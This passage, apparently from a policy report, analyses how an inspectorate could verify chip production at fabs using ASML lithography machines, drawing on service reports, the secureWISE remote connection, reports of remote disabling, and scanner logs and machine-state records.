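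Sanne van der Lugt, a China expert at the Leiden Asia Center, called the report recklessly thin. In *ASML deserved better*, Van der Lugt (2025) objected that the report never identified the parts ASML had delivered or the systems they were for, so it did not separate trivial parts from strategic ones or old technology from new. This is a fair criticism of the evidence, although ASML could have answered both questions and chose not to. The trade data were vague even about a whole machine. Nieuwsuur said that the Shenzhen International Quantum Academy had received a DUV machine from ASML, but could not establish which type. ASML's reply mentioned only parts and materials on the list.

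ASML's own order file would be more informative, since it should contain the part number and usually the machine that needed the part. An inspectorate with that file could have quickly answered van der Lugt's two questions. It still would not have known what the institute made, because the same part adjusts a scanner whether the chips are for a radar or a washing machine. Techzine reported that Nieuwsuur could not determine the end products of the other chipmakers on the list either.

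The order would still have been a useful lead to a machine, because a research institute has little reason to buy an adjustment part unless it has a scanner to adjust or is buying for someone who does. Van der Lugt also argued that the Dutch government lacks the people and expertise to vet every component of a lithography machine. An inspectorate would face the same limit, so it would do better to track a few parts that wear with use than to collect every order for a screw.

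### Engineers as witnesses

Service reports have an advantage over most evidence that inspectors collect because engineers write them for each other rather than for inspectors. An engineer describes a fault so that the next shift can repair it, and a false report would soon cause trouble for colleagues. A report from the day of the repair is also more reliable than an engineer's memory a year later. When a fault reaches regional specialists, people in several places have records of it, so the account is harder to change afterwards. But if other offices resolve as large a share of problems locally as Alameda's does, only about one fault in twenty reaches those specialists.

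Asking engineers to testify would be much harder. They have duties of confidentiality to ASML and its customers, and fabs can escort them, forbid phones and cameras, and limit them to the machine they came to repair. Many also live where they work, and 72 percent of ASML's employees are nationals of the country where they are employed. An engineer from Wuxi who told a foreign body about a Wuxi fab could lose their career and might be prosecuted for revealing commercial or state secrets. Even an engineer who had said nothing could come under suspicion if an inspection went badly for the fab. ASML's advertisement for Wuxi requires candidates to have legal authorisation to handle technology controlled by the United States, which may make a Chinese customer doubt their loyalties.

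Suspicion would also threaten ASML's access. Neefs and colleagues note that manufacturers such as ASML usually have no authority over how customers maintain their machines. A fab that regarded the engineers as informants could admit them less often, give more of the work to its own staff, or hire an independent repair firm. This would be expensive for an advanced fab. Neefs and colleagues cite an average cost of €72,000 for each hour that a lithography machine is down, and recovering from a day's stoppage can take up to 27 days. A fab with older DUV machines could do without ASML more easily. The inspectorate would then lose the service reports and parts orders as well as the engineers as witnesses.

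It would be safer for the fab to agree in advance that ASML may give the inspectorate copies of specified service records, without the engineers' names. The fab would know what the inspectorate receives, and the engineers would do only their normal work. Nobody should ask them to count the neighbouring machines or look out for a new clean room. The inspectorate would have to send its own inspectors to look for such things, which are among the most interesting an engineer can see.

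## The remote connection and the reported power to disable machines

ASML's engineers diagnose many faults without entering the fab. Scanners send them log files over a private network, and an engineer in another country can view a machine's screen or, if the operator approves, take control of it. An inspectorate would want to use this connection because it can provide data every day, whereas parts orders and visits are irregular. But according to a 2024 press report, ASML can also shut down its most advanced machines remotely, which gives any owner who believes the report a reason to cut the connection.

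### From the scanner to ASML

According to *A World-Wide-Secure-Web* (Gerhardt, 2025), ASML has used a system called secureWISE since 2005, and it supports all of the company's equipment. Eduard Gerhardt, a senior system engineer at ASML, described the system at a conference in California in December 2025. This means a fab can connect any ASML machine, though not every fab necessarily does.

ASML does not own secureWISE. The American software company PDF Solutions announced in February 2025 that it was buying the system from Telit, a maker of connected-device technology. At the time, more than 100 equipment makers used it to reach their machines in over 190 fabs. PDF Solutions' *Addressing semiconductor cybersecurity challenges through industry standards and secure frameworks* puts the number of fabs at more than 300. *secureWISE balancing security and access in semiconductor manufacturing*,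 also from PDF Solutions, explains that the industry wanted a neutral go-between because otherwise each fab and each equipment maker would have had to accept or reject the other's system. With secureWISE, a fab needs one outside connection instead of dozens, and ASML doesn't need a separate one for every customer.

Suppose an engineer in Veldhoven wants last night's log files from a scanner in South Korea. The scanner is on the fab's isolated production network. A secureWISE server sits between that network and the outside, with firewalls on both sides. The server checks who the engineer is and whether they have permission to use that scanner. It then copies the files to a holding area, scans them for viruses and records the transfer.

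The encrypted files travel from the server over serviceNET, a private network that belongs to secureWISE and is closed to the public internet. *SecureWISE Network* (Hutchinson, 2025) lists regional hubs in North America, Europe and Asia, including one in Taiwan and one in mainland China. A final link carries the files from serviceNET to ASML. Software updates can take the same route in reverse.

The route of a scanner's remote connection gives some evidence of where the scanner is. A scanner that connects through a particular fab's server is probably at that fab, and if its owner moved it to another site, it would normally connect through a different server. The evidence is coarse, however, because a fab's internal network can extend to several buildings.

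### What engineers can do through it

Gerhardt lists five forms of access. *secureWISE & Cybersecurity in Semi* (Swanson, 2025) describes the permissions that go with them. Grant Swanson directs the secureWISE business in Taiwan.

| Form of access | What an ASML engineer can do | What the fab can restrict |
|---|---|---|
| File downloads | Collect log and status files on demand, at set times or after set events | The folders and files that ASML may copy |
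| Web monitoring | Read status pages from the machine's web server, by hand or automatically | Who may read them |
| Viewing a screen | See what the machine's computer displays | Who may look, and whether someone at the machine must approve |
| Taking control | Operate the machine's computer from a distance | Who may do so, and whether someone at the machine must approve |
| Authorised commands | Send a command from an approved list and read the reply | Who may send them |

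File downloads and automated web monitoring would be the most useful to an inspectorate because they produce a regular series of data, while the other forms leave traces mainly when something has gone wrong. PDF Solutions' *Secure Remote Access to Semiconductor Equipment* advertises daily collection of log files from all of an equipment maker's machines worldwide. Gerhardt says that lithography machines need monitoring around the clock, and that ASML uses the data to predict maintenance and improve production as well as to repair faults. Engineers use the term "telemetry" for data that a machine sends automatically.

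In Gerhardt's list, an engineer can take control only "upon operator approval", but viewing has no such condition. However, secureWISE lets a fab require approval at the machine for either viewing or control.

The authorised commands may be the most limited form of access. Swanson describes them as predefined commands for common diagnostic and status checks, and as "generally passive in design". An engineer might use one to check how full a disk is. The word "generally" allows for exceptions, and neither Swanson nor Gerhardt lists the commands that ASML can send to a scanner.

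### Who controls the link

The fab controls most of the remote connection. Its own administrators set the permissions in secureWISE, for a whole team or a single person, and can change them at any time. The server also records what each user does and when, so the fab can check afterwards which files ASML took. If the fab no longer trusts these controls, it can unplug the server.

A fab that uses secureWISE does not have complete control over the remote connection, because PDF Solutions, an American company, maintains the servers and updates their software. The fab therefore has to trust PDF Solutions as well as ASML. This may matter little to Intel, which is standardising on secureWISE worldwide, but more to a Chinese chipmaker that expects new American export controls.

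ASML's customers have long been cautious about outside access. In slides from 2017, ASML described fabs as "dark sites", where its equipment sent frequent status reports and its staff intervened under the customer's escort. The slides concern the computing platform that ASML places beside its scanners, not the scanners themselves, so they are weak evidence of how anyone reached a scanner at the time. Gerhardt is the better source for current practice, and his rule about operator approval is a remote version of the escort.

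Some fabs still refuse all remote access. Abegglen (2025), in *Secure Remote Connectivity in Semiconductor*, complains that the belief that "no access is the only safe access" has survived in the industry for more than 20 years. He was promoting secureWISE, which gave him reason to portray the belief as outdated but not to exaggerate how common it still is among his potential customers. He adds that some fabs regard remote access as a privilege for a few equipment makers. ASML is probably one of them, because an hour of a scanner's time is worth so much.

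Abegglen also warns that people without a proper connection resort to USB drives, email attachments and unofficial links, which he considers more dangerous. These routes are also a problem for an inspectorate, because when a fab's employee copies log files to a drive for an engineer, the fab chooses which files to copy, and nobody outside can tell how many it left out.

A fab can also choose to share much more than fault data. Swanson describes an optional link between secureWISE and the fab's manufacturing execution system, the software that tracks wafers through the factory. This software sends the server the state of each machine, and the server opens or closes remote access based on that state. A fab could, for instance, block outside engineers from connecting to a scanner while it is exposing wafers. Swanson's diagram also includes the availability of critical modules and the monitoring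 of wafer starts.

Wafer starts are one of the five items in the model declaration, so an inspectorate would want to check them. The existing connection could already carry this figure, but the fab would have to permit it, and few fabs would have a commercial reason to share it with ASML. Swanson does not name a fab that shares it this way.

### When a machine goes silent

When ASML denied in June 2026 that an EUV machine had reached China, it relied partly on this kind of remote connection. It circulated a document in Washington that counted 314 machines in use. According to TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026), ASML wrote that its monitoring automatically detects interruptions, unusual behaviour and lost connections in any EUV machine.

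This is compatible with customers controlling the link. If a fab closes ASML's access to a scanner, the data stops and ASML notices. The claim depends on every EUV owner having connected its machines in the first place, because ASML cannot notice the loss of a connection that never existed. ASML has few EUV customers and could easily know whether they all did. It made the claim only about EUV machines, and the claim does not imply anything similar about the much larger number of DUV machines.

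ASML can easily detect when a machine stops sending messages, because an expected message does not arrive. How soon it notices depends on how often messages are due. It could take minutes with continuous monitoring, or a day with a daily file download.

The cause of a lost connection is harder to find because the data passes through so many systems. The scanner may have lost power, or an engineer may have disconnected it for maintenance. The fab may have changed a permission or moved the machine. The secureWISE server, serviceNET or ASML's own systems may have failed. PDF Solutions says the secureWISE server is available 99.904 percent of the time overall. If that is typical of each site, a fab's server is down for about eight hours a year, and 300 fabs together would have some 2,500 hours of outages a year unrelated to any scanner.

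ASML can rule out some of these causes remotely. If every machine in a fab stops sending data at the same moment, the server or the network connection has probably failed, or the fab has closed all access. If one scanner stops while others nearby continue, the cause probably lies with that scanner or its permissions. PDF Solutions also has evidence, since according to Hutchinson it measures all traffic on serviceNET for billing and receives alerts about failures and anomalies. The server at the fab also keeps a log, which should show whether an administrator blocked ASML's access.

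An inspectorate could compare these three sets of records with the fab's explanation. Suppose a fab says that a network failure disconnected one scanner for two weeks. If PDF Solutions recorded no failure and the other scanners behind the same server kept sending files, the explanation is probably false. The fab would find it hard to hide a false explanation, because it controls only one of the three sets of records.

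When a scanner sends no data, the records cannot show whether it is switched off while it waits for a part or packed in a crate. The neighbouring machines work normally in either case, so someone has to check in person.

The amount of traffic also cannot replace the contents of the files. Gerhardt says machine data has tripled over the past ten years, partly because machines record more. A scanner may also send more data when it is broken, because engineers download extra files to find the fault. PDF Solutions' billing records would therefore help to show when a machine was connected, but would be a poor guide to how hard it was working.

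### The 2024 report of remote disabling

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous people familiar with the matter, that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable the world's most sophisticated chipmaking machines if China invaded Taiwan. In the version printed by the Taipei Times, two of these people said American officials had privately raised the danger of an invasion with Dutch and Taiwanese officials. Two others said the Dutch government had met ASML about the threat, and that ASML had reassured officials that it could disable the machines remotely. They also said the Netherlands had run simulations of an invasion to assess the risks.

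The reported power applied to EUV machines, which need regular servicing and updates. The sources said that as part of this work ASML could force a shut-off that would act as a "kill switch". They also said the machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. The White House National Security Council and the American defence and commerce departments did not respond.

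The story spread quickly, but most of the coverage came from one Bloomberg article. South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* is a copy of it. The Register's *ASML could brick Taiwan's chipmaking machines in case of uninvited guests* (2024) added that ASML would not discuss a "kill switch" but confirmed that its machines, like most chipmaking equipment, need a lot of maintenance to keep running.

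TNW's *Chip wars* (2024) also got no comment from ASML. It pointed out that ASML's software controls every part of its lithography systems and contains millions of lines of code, and suggested that one of those lines might well be a "kill switch". This reasoning is weak because software that controls a machine must be able to stop it, if only for safety, whether or not someone in Veldhoven can trigger the stop.

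Two days after the first report, a lawmaker asked Taiwan's new technology minister, Wu Cheng-wen, about it. Bloomberg's *Taiwan Minister Says Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Off* (2024) reports that Wu said current technology makes a remote shutdown possible, and that people can remotely control and stop any machinery "if it is linked online". Wu was speaking about connected machines in general, so his answer is not official confirmation that ASML's machines can be disabled remotely.

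ASML's *Statement relating to recent book publication* (November 2025), a response to a new Dutch book about the company, called any reference to an offer by ASML to act on a government's behalf factually incorrect and misleading. This denial might cover a promise to disable machines for the Dutch government, but it does not address whether ASML is able to disable them. The 2026 document, as the press described it, was about detecting and moving machines rather than stopping them.

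The evidence that ASML can disable its machines remotely is mainly what two anonymous people said the company told Dutch officials. They may well have reported it accurately, but ASML had reason to sound confident, because it was talking to a government that was worried about an invasion and controlled ASML's export licences.

### Three ways to stop a machine

Bloomberg's article supports at least three readings. ASML might have a dedicated command that stops a scanner, disable the machines through software updates, or stop servicing them.

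The phrase "kill switch" suggests a dedicated command to disable a machine. Andrew Buss, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told The Register that he would not be surprised if governments had made such a function a condition of export, though he cited no licence that contains one. To use the command, ASML would need to know which machine to address and whether the command had worked, but it would not need any data about the wafers inside.

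If the command travelled through secureWISE, the fab's server would have to let it pass. In an invasion TSMC would probably want it to, and could stop the machines itself in any case. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had told CNN that "nobody can control TSMC by force", because an invasion would leave its fabs inoperable. But an invading army that controlled the building could unplug the connection before any command arrived. ASML could avoid this with a timer that stopped the machine unless ASML regularly renewed it, but none of the reports describes one. The power may therefore depend largely on the owner's cooperation, so an inspectorate should not assume that ASML could shut down a fab that was breaking an agreement.

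The second method, a software update, is closest to what Bloomberg's sources described. Richard Gordon, a former vice president at the research firm Gartner, told The Register that ASML regularly updates software remotely and could shut machines down that way. ASML would need to know the machine's model, configuration and current software version, which it also needs for ordinary service, but not which chips the machine prints.

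The fab would also have to install the update. A careful owner could try it on one scanner first and refuse it for the others if that scanner stopped. SEMI, the chip equipment industry's association, suggests in *From static compliance to operational proof* that such care is becoming more important. It argues that knowing a machine was secure on delivery is no longer enough, and that equipment should be able to show continuously that it is operating securely and reliably.

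ASML could withhold an update instead of sending a harmful one. The scanner would keep running on its old software, so this would be a slow form of pressure. It would matter most when a fault needed a software fix or the owner wanted to install a new part that the old version did not support.

The evidence is strongest for withdrawal of service, because ASML itself confirmed that the machines depend on maintenance. Buss said they would probably not last long without their manufacturer's support. Gordon reported a widespread view that an invader would find them so hard to run without ASML's staff that disabling them would be unnecessary. None of the people quoted said how many weeks or months the machines would last. That would depend on the stock of parts and the skill of the owner's staff. TSMC, for example, does some routine maintenance itself under a joint service contract.

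ASML could withdraw service from a fab by no longer sending engineers and parts, and it would need to know almost nothing about what the machines were doing. It would then also stop receiving service reports and returned parts from that fab. The MATCH Act could have the same effect for many DUV machines in China.

Remote disabling could prevent production, but Gordon also pointed out that China could still obtain a disabled machine and reverse-engineer it.

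### Stopping a machine without knowing what it makes

All three methods require ASML to know which machine it is dealing with, and some require it to know the machine's condition, but none requires it to know what the machine is producing. ASML could stop a scanner without knowing whether it was printing AI processors or phone chips. Even if ASML proved that it could disable every EUV machine in the world, an inspectorate would learn nothing new about how many AI chips those machines produce.

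A serious objection to this is that a company that can install software on a machine could presumably install software that copies the machine's files, including those that describe the product. If so, the power to stop the machine would also give ASML the means to find out what it makes, even if ASML had never used those means.

But the copied files would still have to leave the fab. If they went through secureWISE, they would pass through a server that logs every transfer and lets the fab decide which folders ASML may read. The system also lets fabs restrict access to production recipes, the stored settings for each layer of a product. ASML says it cannot access its customers' proprietary data. Taken literally, this is probably too strong, because an engineer who views a screen with the fab's permission sees whatever is on it. The claim is more plausible if it means that ASML cannot take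 such data without the customer's consent. Either way, an inspectorate could not count on ASML already having the information.

A fab's security staff will worry about what ASML could do as well as what it does. They cannot inspect every line of ASML's software, and since 2024 they have had a published report that the company assured a government it could turn machines off. Even if they think there is only a one in a hundred chance that the report is true and that someone might use this power against them, disconnecting may seem a worthwhile precaution for a fab worth billions.

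Going without the remote connection is costly. *eProbe User Experience with secureWISE* (Schwarz 2025) compares customers of another chipmaking tool, PDF Solutions' eProbe, with and without the connection. Connected customers needed five or fewer support visits in four years, or little more than one a year. Unconnected customers needed close to 20 in two years, or about ten a year. Each of those visits lasted one to two weeks, and machines were down for longer. The paper covers only software work and does not give the number of machines in each group, and Schwarz's company sells the connection. Even so, the difference is large, and a scanner's downtime probably costs more than an eProbe's.

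Disconnecting a machine from ASML protects against only some of the danger. It would block a command from ASML and any update sent over the network, but an engineer could still bring an update on a drive, and the fab would have to accept or refuse it. Disconnecting doesn't protect against a withdrawal of service, and it makes the fab more dependent on engineers who travel to the site. An owner who thinks withdrawal is the main threat would do better to stay connected and stockpile parts.

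The owners most likely to disconnect are those who expect the Dutch or American government to turn against them, and an inspectorate would probably want data from many of the same fabs. If a fab disconnected, ASML could not tell remotely whether it was hiding production or feared that its machines would be disabled. Service visits would still provide some information. If Schwarz's experience also applies to scanners, a disconnected fab needs more visits, and each one produces a report from someone who has seen the machine in person.

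An agreement could reduce the fear of remote shutdown by separating data from control. An inspectorate needs to receive information from the fab but doesn't need to send anything in. The permissions in secureWISE already let a fab approve downloads of certain files while refusing remote control and commands. A more suspicious owner could insist on hardware that physically lets data flow only out of the fab, so that nobody could use the connection to stop a scanner. The owner could take software updates by another route after testing them.

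The agreement would also have to cover fabs that disconnect anyway. It could require them to give notice, state the reason and admit an inspector within a few days to confirm that the scanners are still there. If a fab's connection dropped without notice, the inspectorate would have grounds for an immediate visit.

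## What a scanner records about its workload and its products

A scanner needs information to expose a wafer, such as which reticle to load, how much light to use and where the previous layer lies. It stores much of this in its logs, along with the time of each step and any faults. Some of these records reach ASML over the remote connection, while others may never leave the fab. An inspectorate could use the records to measure a machine's workload quite closely, but it would learn much less about what the machine makes.

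### What the logs contain

Canon described a scanner's production log in a patent application, *Data Transmission Method, Non-Transitory Storage Medium, Data Transmission Device, Lithography Apparatus* (2017). In this design, the fab's host computer sends the scanner a job, and the scanner logs the job's name and the time. When a wafer arrives, the scanner adds an entry with the wafer's identifier. Entries can also include the lot name (a lot is a batch of wafers that travel together), the recipe name, the wafer's slot in its cassette and the reticle's identifier, which the scanner can read from a barcode. Canon may never have built exactly this system, but many of the same items appear in documents about ASML's machines.

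*ASML PAS 5500 Job Creation* (2020), from the Rochester Institute of Technology's SMFL laboratory, explains how to write a recipe for an older ASML machine. The user enters the size of the image, the spacing of the images on the wafer, the number of chips in each image, and the reticle for each layer. The user also sets the focus, the lighting and the dose, which is the amount of light energy that reaches each square centimetre of resist. A log that gives only the recipe's name contains none of these settings, so an inspector might need the recipe file as well.

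Scanners also measure the wafers. Raaijmakers explains in the Dutch trade publication Bits&Chips that one sensor in a recent ASML scanner maps the height of the wafer's surface and another locates its alignment marks. The machine does this before each exposure because earlier processing changes the wafer. According to a MathWorks case study, ASML could measure overlay, the accuracy with which one layer lines up with another, on only about 24 percent of wafers, so it trained a model to estimate overlay on the rest from these alignment measurements.

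Fault messages are a separate kind of record. *Feature Selection for Fault Detection and Prediction based on Event Log Analysis* (Li and van Leeuwen, 2022) used logs from 12 lithography machines, whose maker it does not name. Each message gives the machine, an event code, a severity, a description and the time to the second. Each machine's log held between about 23,000 and 107,000 messages. Li and van Leeuwen counted how often each kind of event occurred per day and looked for unusual days. Using the 40 most relevant kinds of event, they detected faults in the wafer-handling robots of 11 machines, compared with five when they used every kind. They did not need to know what the machines were printing, so a fab could give ASML useful fault data while withholding its production data.

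| Record | Use to an inspectorate | Does it leave the fab? |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers exposed by each machine | Workload | Yes, ASML publishes figures based on it |
| Downtime | Availability | Yes, ASML publishes figures based on it |
| Fault messages | Reasons for downtime | Yes, ASML uses log files to diagnose faults |
| Job, lot and wafer identifiers | Following wafers between machines | Known only to exist |
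| Recipe and reticle names | Separating products and layers | Known only to exist |
| Dose, field size and field layout | Clues to the process and chip size | Known only to exist |
| Alignment and height measurements | Confirming that real wafers passed through | ASML has used alignment data, but MathWorks does not say whose |

The records in the lower half of the table may also reach ASML, but Gerhardt does not specify which fields are in the files that ASML downloads. In Canon's application, "the outside" means outside the scanner, and data sent there often goes to the fab's own computer.

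Canon's design has two features that would suit an inspectorate. The machine stores a list of the types of log entry it should send out, so a fab could release some types and withhold others. It also gives wafers serial numbers, which restart only after reaching a very high number. If someone deleted a hundred wafers from the log, there would be a gap of a hundred in the numbers. To hide the deletion, they would have to renumber every later entry and reset the machine's counter.

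### Machine states and a sample week

The times in a log can also show how a machine spent its week. Chipmakers and equipment makers share a standard for this, SEMI E10, which assigns every hour to one of six states. The hours below are for an invented EUV machine.

| State | Meaning | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Productive | Processing wafers for production, including repeats of failed exposures | 105 |
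| Standby | Fit to run, but without wafers or an operator | 21 |
| Engineering | Fit to run, but in use for experiments or process tests | 14 |
| Scheduled downtime | Planned maintenance | 8 |
| Unscheduled downtime | Repairs after a fault | 12 |
| Non-scheduled | Time when the fab did not plan to use the machine, such as a holiday | 8 |

Tallo, in *Data-driven continuous improvement in the sub-fab is critical for HVM EUV lithography*, gives the standard's formula for availability, which is uptime divided by operations time. Operations time is the whole week less the non-scheduled hours, or 160 hours here. Uptime is the sum of the productive, standby and engineering hours, or 140. Time spent waiting for a spare part counts as downtime. Utilisation is the productive share of uptime:

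Availability = 140 / 160 = 87.5%

Utilisation = 105 / 140 = 75%

Other definitions of utilisation are common. If the fab divided its productive hours by all 168 hours in the week, it would report 62.5 percent for the same machine. A capacity declaration therefore has to state the formula as well as the result.

Fabs could also change the result by relabelling hours. Suppose this fab moved 14 hours from standby to non-scheduled to hide spare capacity. Utilisation would rise to 83 percent, although the machine had exposed the same wafers. Availability would fall only slightly, to 86 percent, so neither figure would look odd. The scanner's log could reveal the change if it showed that the machine was switched on and ready during those hours. An inspectorate should therefore ask for the hours in each state as well as the percentages.

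The number of productive hours does not determine how many wafers a machine exposed. At 220 wafers an hour, 105 hours would allow 23,100 exposure passes. If the log recorded 18,900, the machine averaged 180 an hour. The lower rate could have an innocent explanation, such as layers that need a higher dose or frequent changes of reticle. The total in the log may also be higher than the production total, because engineering work exposes wafers too.

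Another outside company, Edwards, may also have data on uptime. It makes the vacuum systems that support EUV machines. Tallo, who works there, wrote around 2019 that Edwards had data from more than 100 of these systems, covering every EUV installation at the time. If Edwards still collects such data, an inspectorate could compare it with ASML's record of when a machine was down. This would check availability rather than output, because a vacuum system can run while the scanner has no wafers.

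### What ASML's published figures prove

ASML's publications show that the company holds data on how its machines are used as well as on their faults. Its 2025 annual report states that customers had run more than 400,000 wafers by the end of that year on its High-NA EUV machines, the newest kind, which have a numerical aperture of 0.55. Malik's *The Future Of EUV*, which draws on ASML's conference presentations, gives a figure of 500,000 for December 2025. Both could be correct, since the annual report gives only a minimum, but the higher figure may include wafers that ASML exposed in its own laboratory.

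The total then grew quickly, passing 1.35 million exposures by mid-July 2026, according to van Gerven (2026), in *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*. By September, ten of the machines were running at four customers. These totals presumably count a wafer again each time it returns for another layer, and they combine very different kinds of work, so nobody could convert the fleet total into a number of chips. ASML and Intel reported that Intel's share, more than a million wafers, included machine tests, research and production.

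ASML's slides in *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023) are better evidence than fleet totals that the company knows how heavily each machine runs. For each week from 2018 to 2022, they plot the most wafers that any one EUV machine exposed in a day. They also count the machines that exposed more than half a million wafers in a calendar year, which rose from one in 2020 to 15 in 2021 and 51 in 2022. To make that count, ASML needed an annual total for every machine that might have qualified. Customers could have supplied these totals on request, but a weekly series over five years looks much more like routine collection.

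ASML measures performance in several ways, and the results are not interchangeable.

| Measure | Figure | How ASML measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Most wafers in one day | More than 3,000, February 2022 | One EUV machine at a customer |
| Best weekly average | More than 2,900 a day, June 2022 | One EUV machine over a week |
| Throughput of the same model as the one-day record | 160 an hour | Specification for 96 full fields at a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre |
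| Throughput of the newest High-NA model | 135 an hour, 2026 | Acceptance test |
| High-NA availability | 84 percent, July 2026 | Across the fleet |

The daily records predate the model that handles 220 wafers an hour, so newer machines have probably beaten them, but they still show how real production compares with the specification. At 160 wafers an hour, a machine that never stopped would expose 3,840 wafers a day. The record of just over 3,000 is 78 percent of that, and typical output is lower than the record. A fab that calculated its capacity by multiplying the hourly specification by 24 would therefore greatly overstate it.

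The average machine's output was far below the record. SemiWiki, an industry website, reported that ASML had shipped 136 EUV systems by the end of March 2022 and that they had exposed about 70 million wafers. A year later, according to Maas and colleagues, the totals were 190 systems and 124 million wafers. The increase of 54 million wafers, spread over an average of 163 machines, is about 900 wafers per machine per day. This average includes older models, research machines and machines still being installed, so it does not mean that production machines stood idle for most of the day. In *Assessing EUV Wafer Output*, Chen (2023) estimated quarterly output from ASML's published totals and fitted a curve to fill the quarters without data. Outsiders can therefore estimate the fleet's average workload, but they need ASML's data for individual machines to check a particular fab.

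Immersion machines are faster. ASML abstracts in the SPIE Digital Library report up to 275 wafers an hour for one model and, in an older paper, more than 3,400 a day for immersion systems in production.

Throughput figures can differ even for one model. The annual report gives 175 wafers an hour for the newest High-NA machine, compared with 135 in the acceptance test. TrendForce's *ASML Advances High-NA EUV Toward HVM as 10 Systems Reportedly Go Live* (2026) links the lower figure to one exposure mode and reports that ASML expects more than 210 an hour in another. An inspectorate would need to know the exposure mode, the dose and the number of fields to compare these figures with a fab's declaration.

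High-NA uptime rose to 84 percent in July 2026, from the 80 percent that Bits&Chips' *ASML's high-NA EUV tech shifts from R&D to production qualification phase* reported earlier in the year. ASML aimed for 90 percent in the fourth quarter and 93 percent in the longer term. SemiWiki put the uptime of ordinary EUV machines at slightly under 90 percent in 2022. Van Gerven does not say whether ASML's figure follows the SEMI E10 formula or leaves out machines that customers are still testing.

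### What exposure data suggest about a product

A die is a single chip on a wafer. It cannot be larger than the field unless the fab joins two exposures, so the field size in a log sets an upper limit on die size. The full field of 26 by 33 millimetres allows a die of up to 858 square millimetres. But a field can hold several smaller dies. If the log shows a field of 24 by 32 millimetres, the reticle might carry one very large processor or eight phone chips of 12 by 8 millimetres each.

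An inspector could look for other clues to the number of dies. The older ASML recipe includes the number of dies in each image, but the user types it in and could enter a false number. The height map may be harder to fake. Circuits leave slight hills and valleys on a wafer, so a field with eight identical dies would probably show eight similar patches on the map.

High-NA machines make the field size harder to interpret. Their "half field" measures 26 by 16.5 millimetres on the wafer (ASML, 2022). A fab would have to join two of these exposures to print an 800-square-millimetre die, so two small fields in the log could belong to one large chip. A small die could also be part of an AI chip, because some AI processors consist of several dies connected during packaging.

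The sequence of layers is a better guide to the process. SemiWiki reported in 2022 that foundries used at least ten EUV layers for their 5-nanometre processes and about 20 for 3-nanometre ones, while memory chips used about five. If inspectors followed a lot through a fab's EUV machines and counted 20 passes, they could infer an advanced logic process. But an ASML employee told SemiWiki that memory might eventually need up to ten EUV exposures per wafer. A newer memory process could then resemble 5-nanometre logic in its EUV count, and inspectors would have to look at the DUV layers as well to tell them apart.

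To count a wafer's passes, inspectors would need to connect the logs of all the scanners it visits, whatever their type. The patent document *Individual wafer history storage for overlay corrections* (2008) describes identifying a wafer by a mark on its surface or by its lot code and position in the lot. If the fab removed these identifiers, the inspectors would know how many wafers each machine exposed but not which passes belonged to the same wafer. Missing logs could also mislead them. Intel has qualified certain layers of its 18A process on both High-NA and ordinary EUV machines, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026), so inspectors who saw only the ordinary machines' logs could conclude that some wafers had skipped a layer.

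Recipe and reticle names help to separate products, but they need not mean anything. *ASML 5500 Mask Making Guidelines*, from UCSB Nanofab, a laboratory at the University of California, Santa Barbara, tells users to choose up to 12 characters of text for the reticle's maker to put in the barcode. The user later types the same text into the scanner's job. UCSB's *ASML 5500* explains that if the user makes a typing error, the scanner reports that the reticle is not present. The scanner checks only that the two codes match, so a chipmaker could use arbitrary names.

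The log also doesn't contain the reticle's pattern, which is on the plate itself and in the design files used to make it. The scanner may record some indirect evidence of the pattern, because reticles heat up and deform during exposure. An ASML abstract in the SPIE Digital Library describes a correction that uses measurements of this deformation. A reticle that absorbs more light should heat up more, so the measurements might indicate how much of the pattern is opaque. That could be enough to tell two reticles apart, but not to identify a circuit.

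### Two large chips made on the same process

Suppose a foundry uses the same 3-nanometre process to make an AI processor and a chip for network switches, which direct traffic in data centres. Both chips have 25-by-32-millimetre dies and need 20 EUV passes. The foundry calls the AI processor KESTREL and the switch chip HERON in its recipes. In one month it finishes 6,000 KESTREL wafers and 2,000 HERON wafers.

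An inspector with full logs from every scanner would find two products with the same field size, number of fields per wafer and sequence of layers. The doses would also be nearly the same, because they depend mainly on the process and the resist. The inspector could conclude that the foundry makes two products on an advanced logic process, that each die could be as large as 800 square millimetres, and that one product accounts for three quarters of the wafers. The logs would not show that KESTREL is the AI processor. Its higher volume might suggest this, but a different foundry could just as easily have a large order for switch chips.

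The more detailed measurements might distinguish an AI processor from a switch chip. An AI processor has large areas of repeated matrix-multiplication circuits, while a switch chip needs more space for fast connections to other equipment. This difference could affect the height of the wafer's surface and the heating of the reticles. But the inspector would need measurements from a known AI processor made on the same process for comparison, and the next AI processor might have a different layout and not match them.

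The logs would become much more useful if inspectors could identify the product once. They could follow one lot made with the KESTREL recipe to the end of production, examine a finished chip and confirm that it was an AI processor. After that, they could count KESTREL wafers in the logs every month. If the foundry renamed the recipe, KESTREL would disappear on the same day that a new product appeared with the same field size, doses and alignment marks, which would give inspectors a good reason to examine another chip.

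### What only the customer's records can show

Fabs keep their own records of each lot in the software that tracks wafers through the factory. *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (2022), a doctoral thesis, used more than ten million rows of this data from a fab with 200-millimetre wafers. The records include the recipe, the layer and the number of wafers in a lot before and after each step. They also distinguish lots for sale from test and engineering lots. A scanner cannot do this reliably, because a fab can run test wafers with the same recipe as the product.

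An inspectorate would need these records, or others held by the fab and its customers, to establish:

- which chip design a recipe or reticle code refers to
- whether the wafers were for sale, for tests or for developing a new process
- how many different wafers entered production, since the scanners' totals include repeated exposures
- how many dies worked, which the fab learns only from tests after exposure
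- which dies the manufacturer later packaged with high-bandwidth memory.

Fabs guard this information closely. *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing* (2026) uses production records that Seagate supplied from one of its factories, but the published data exclude confidential product information, specific recipes and yield. With the remaining 10,865 records, the researchers could still follow 22 lots through the factory and look for bottlenecks. A fab could give an inspectorate records with similar omissions, so that inspectors could check its workload without seeing what it makes. The researchers also found some discrepancies that they attributed to missing or late entries, so inspectors should not treat every discrepancy as evidence of cheating.

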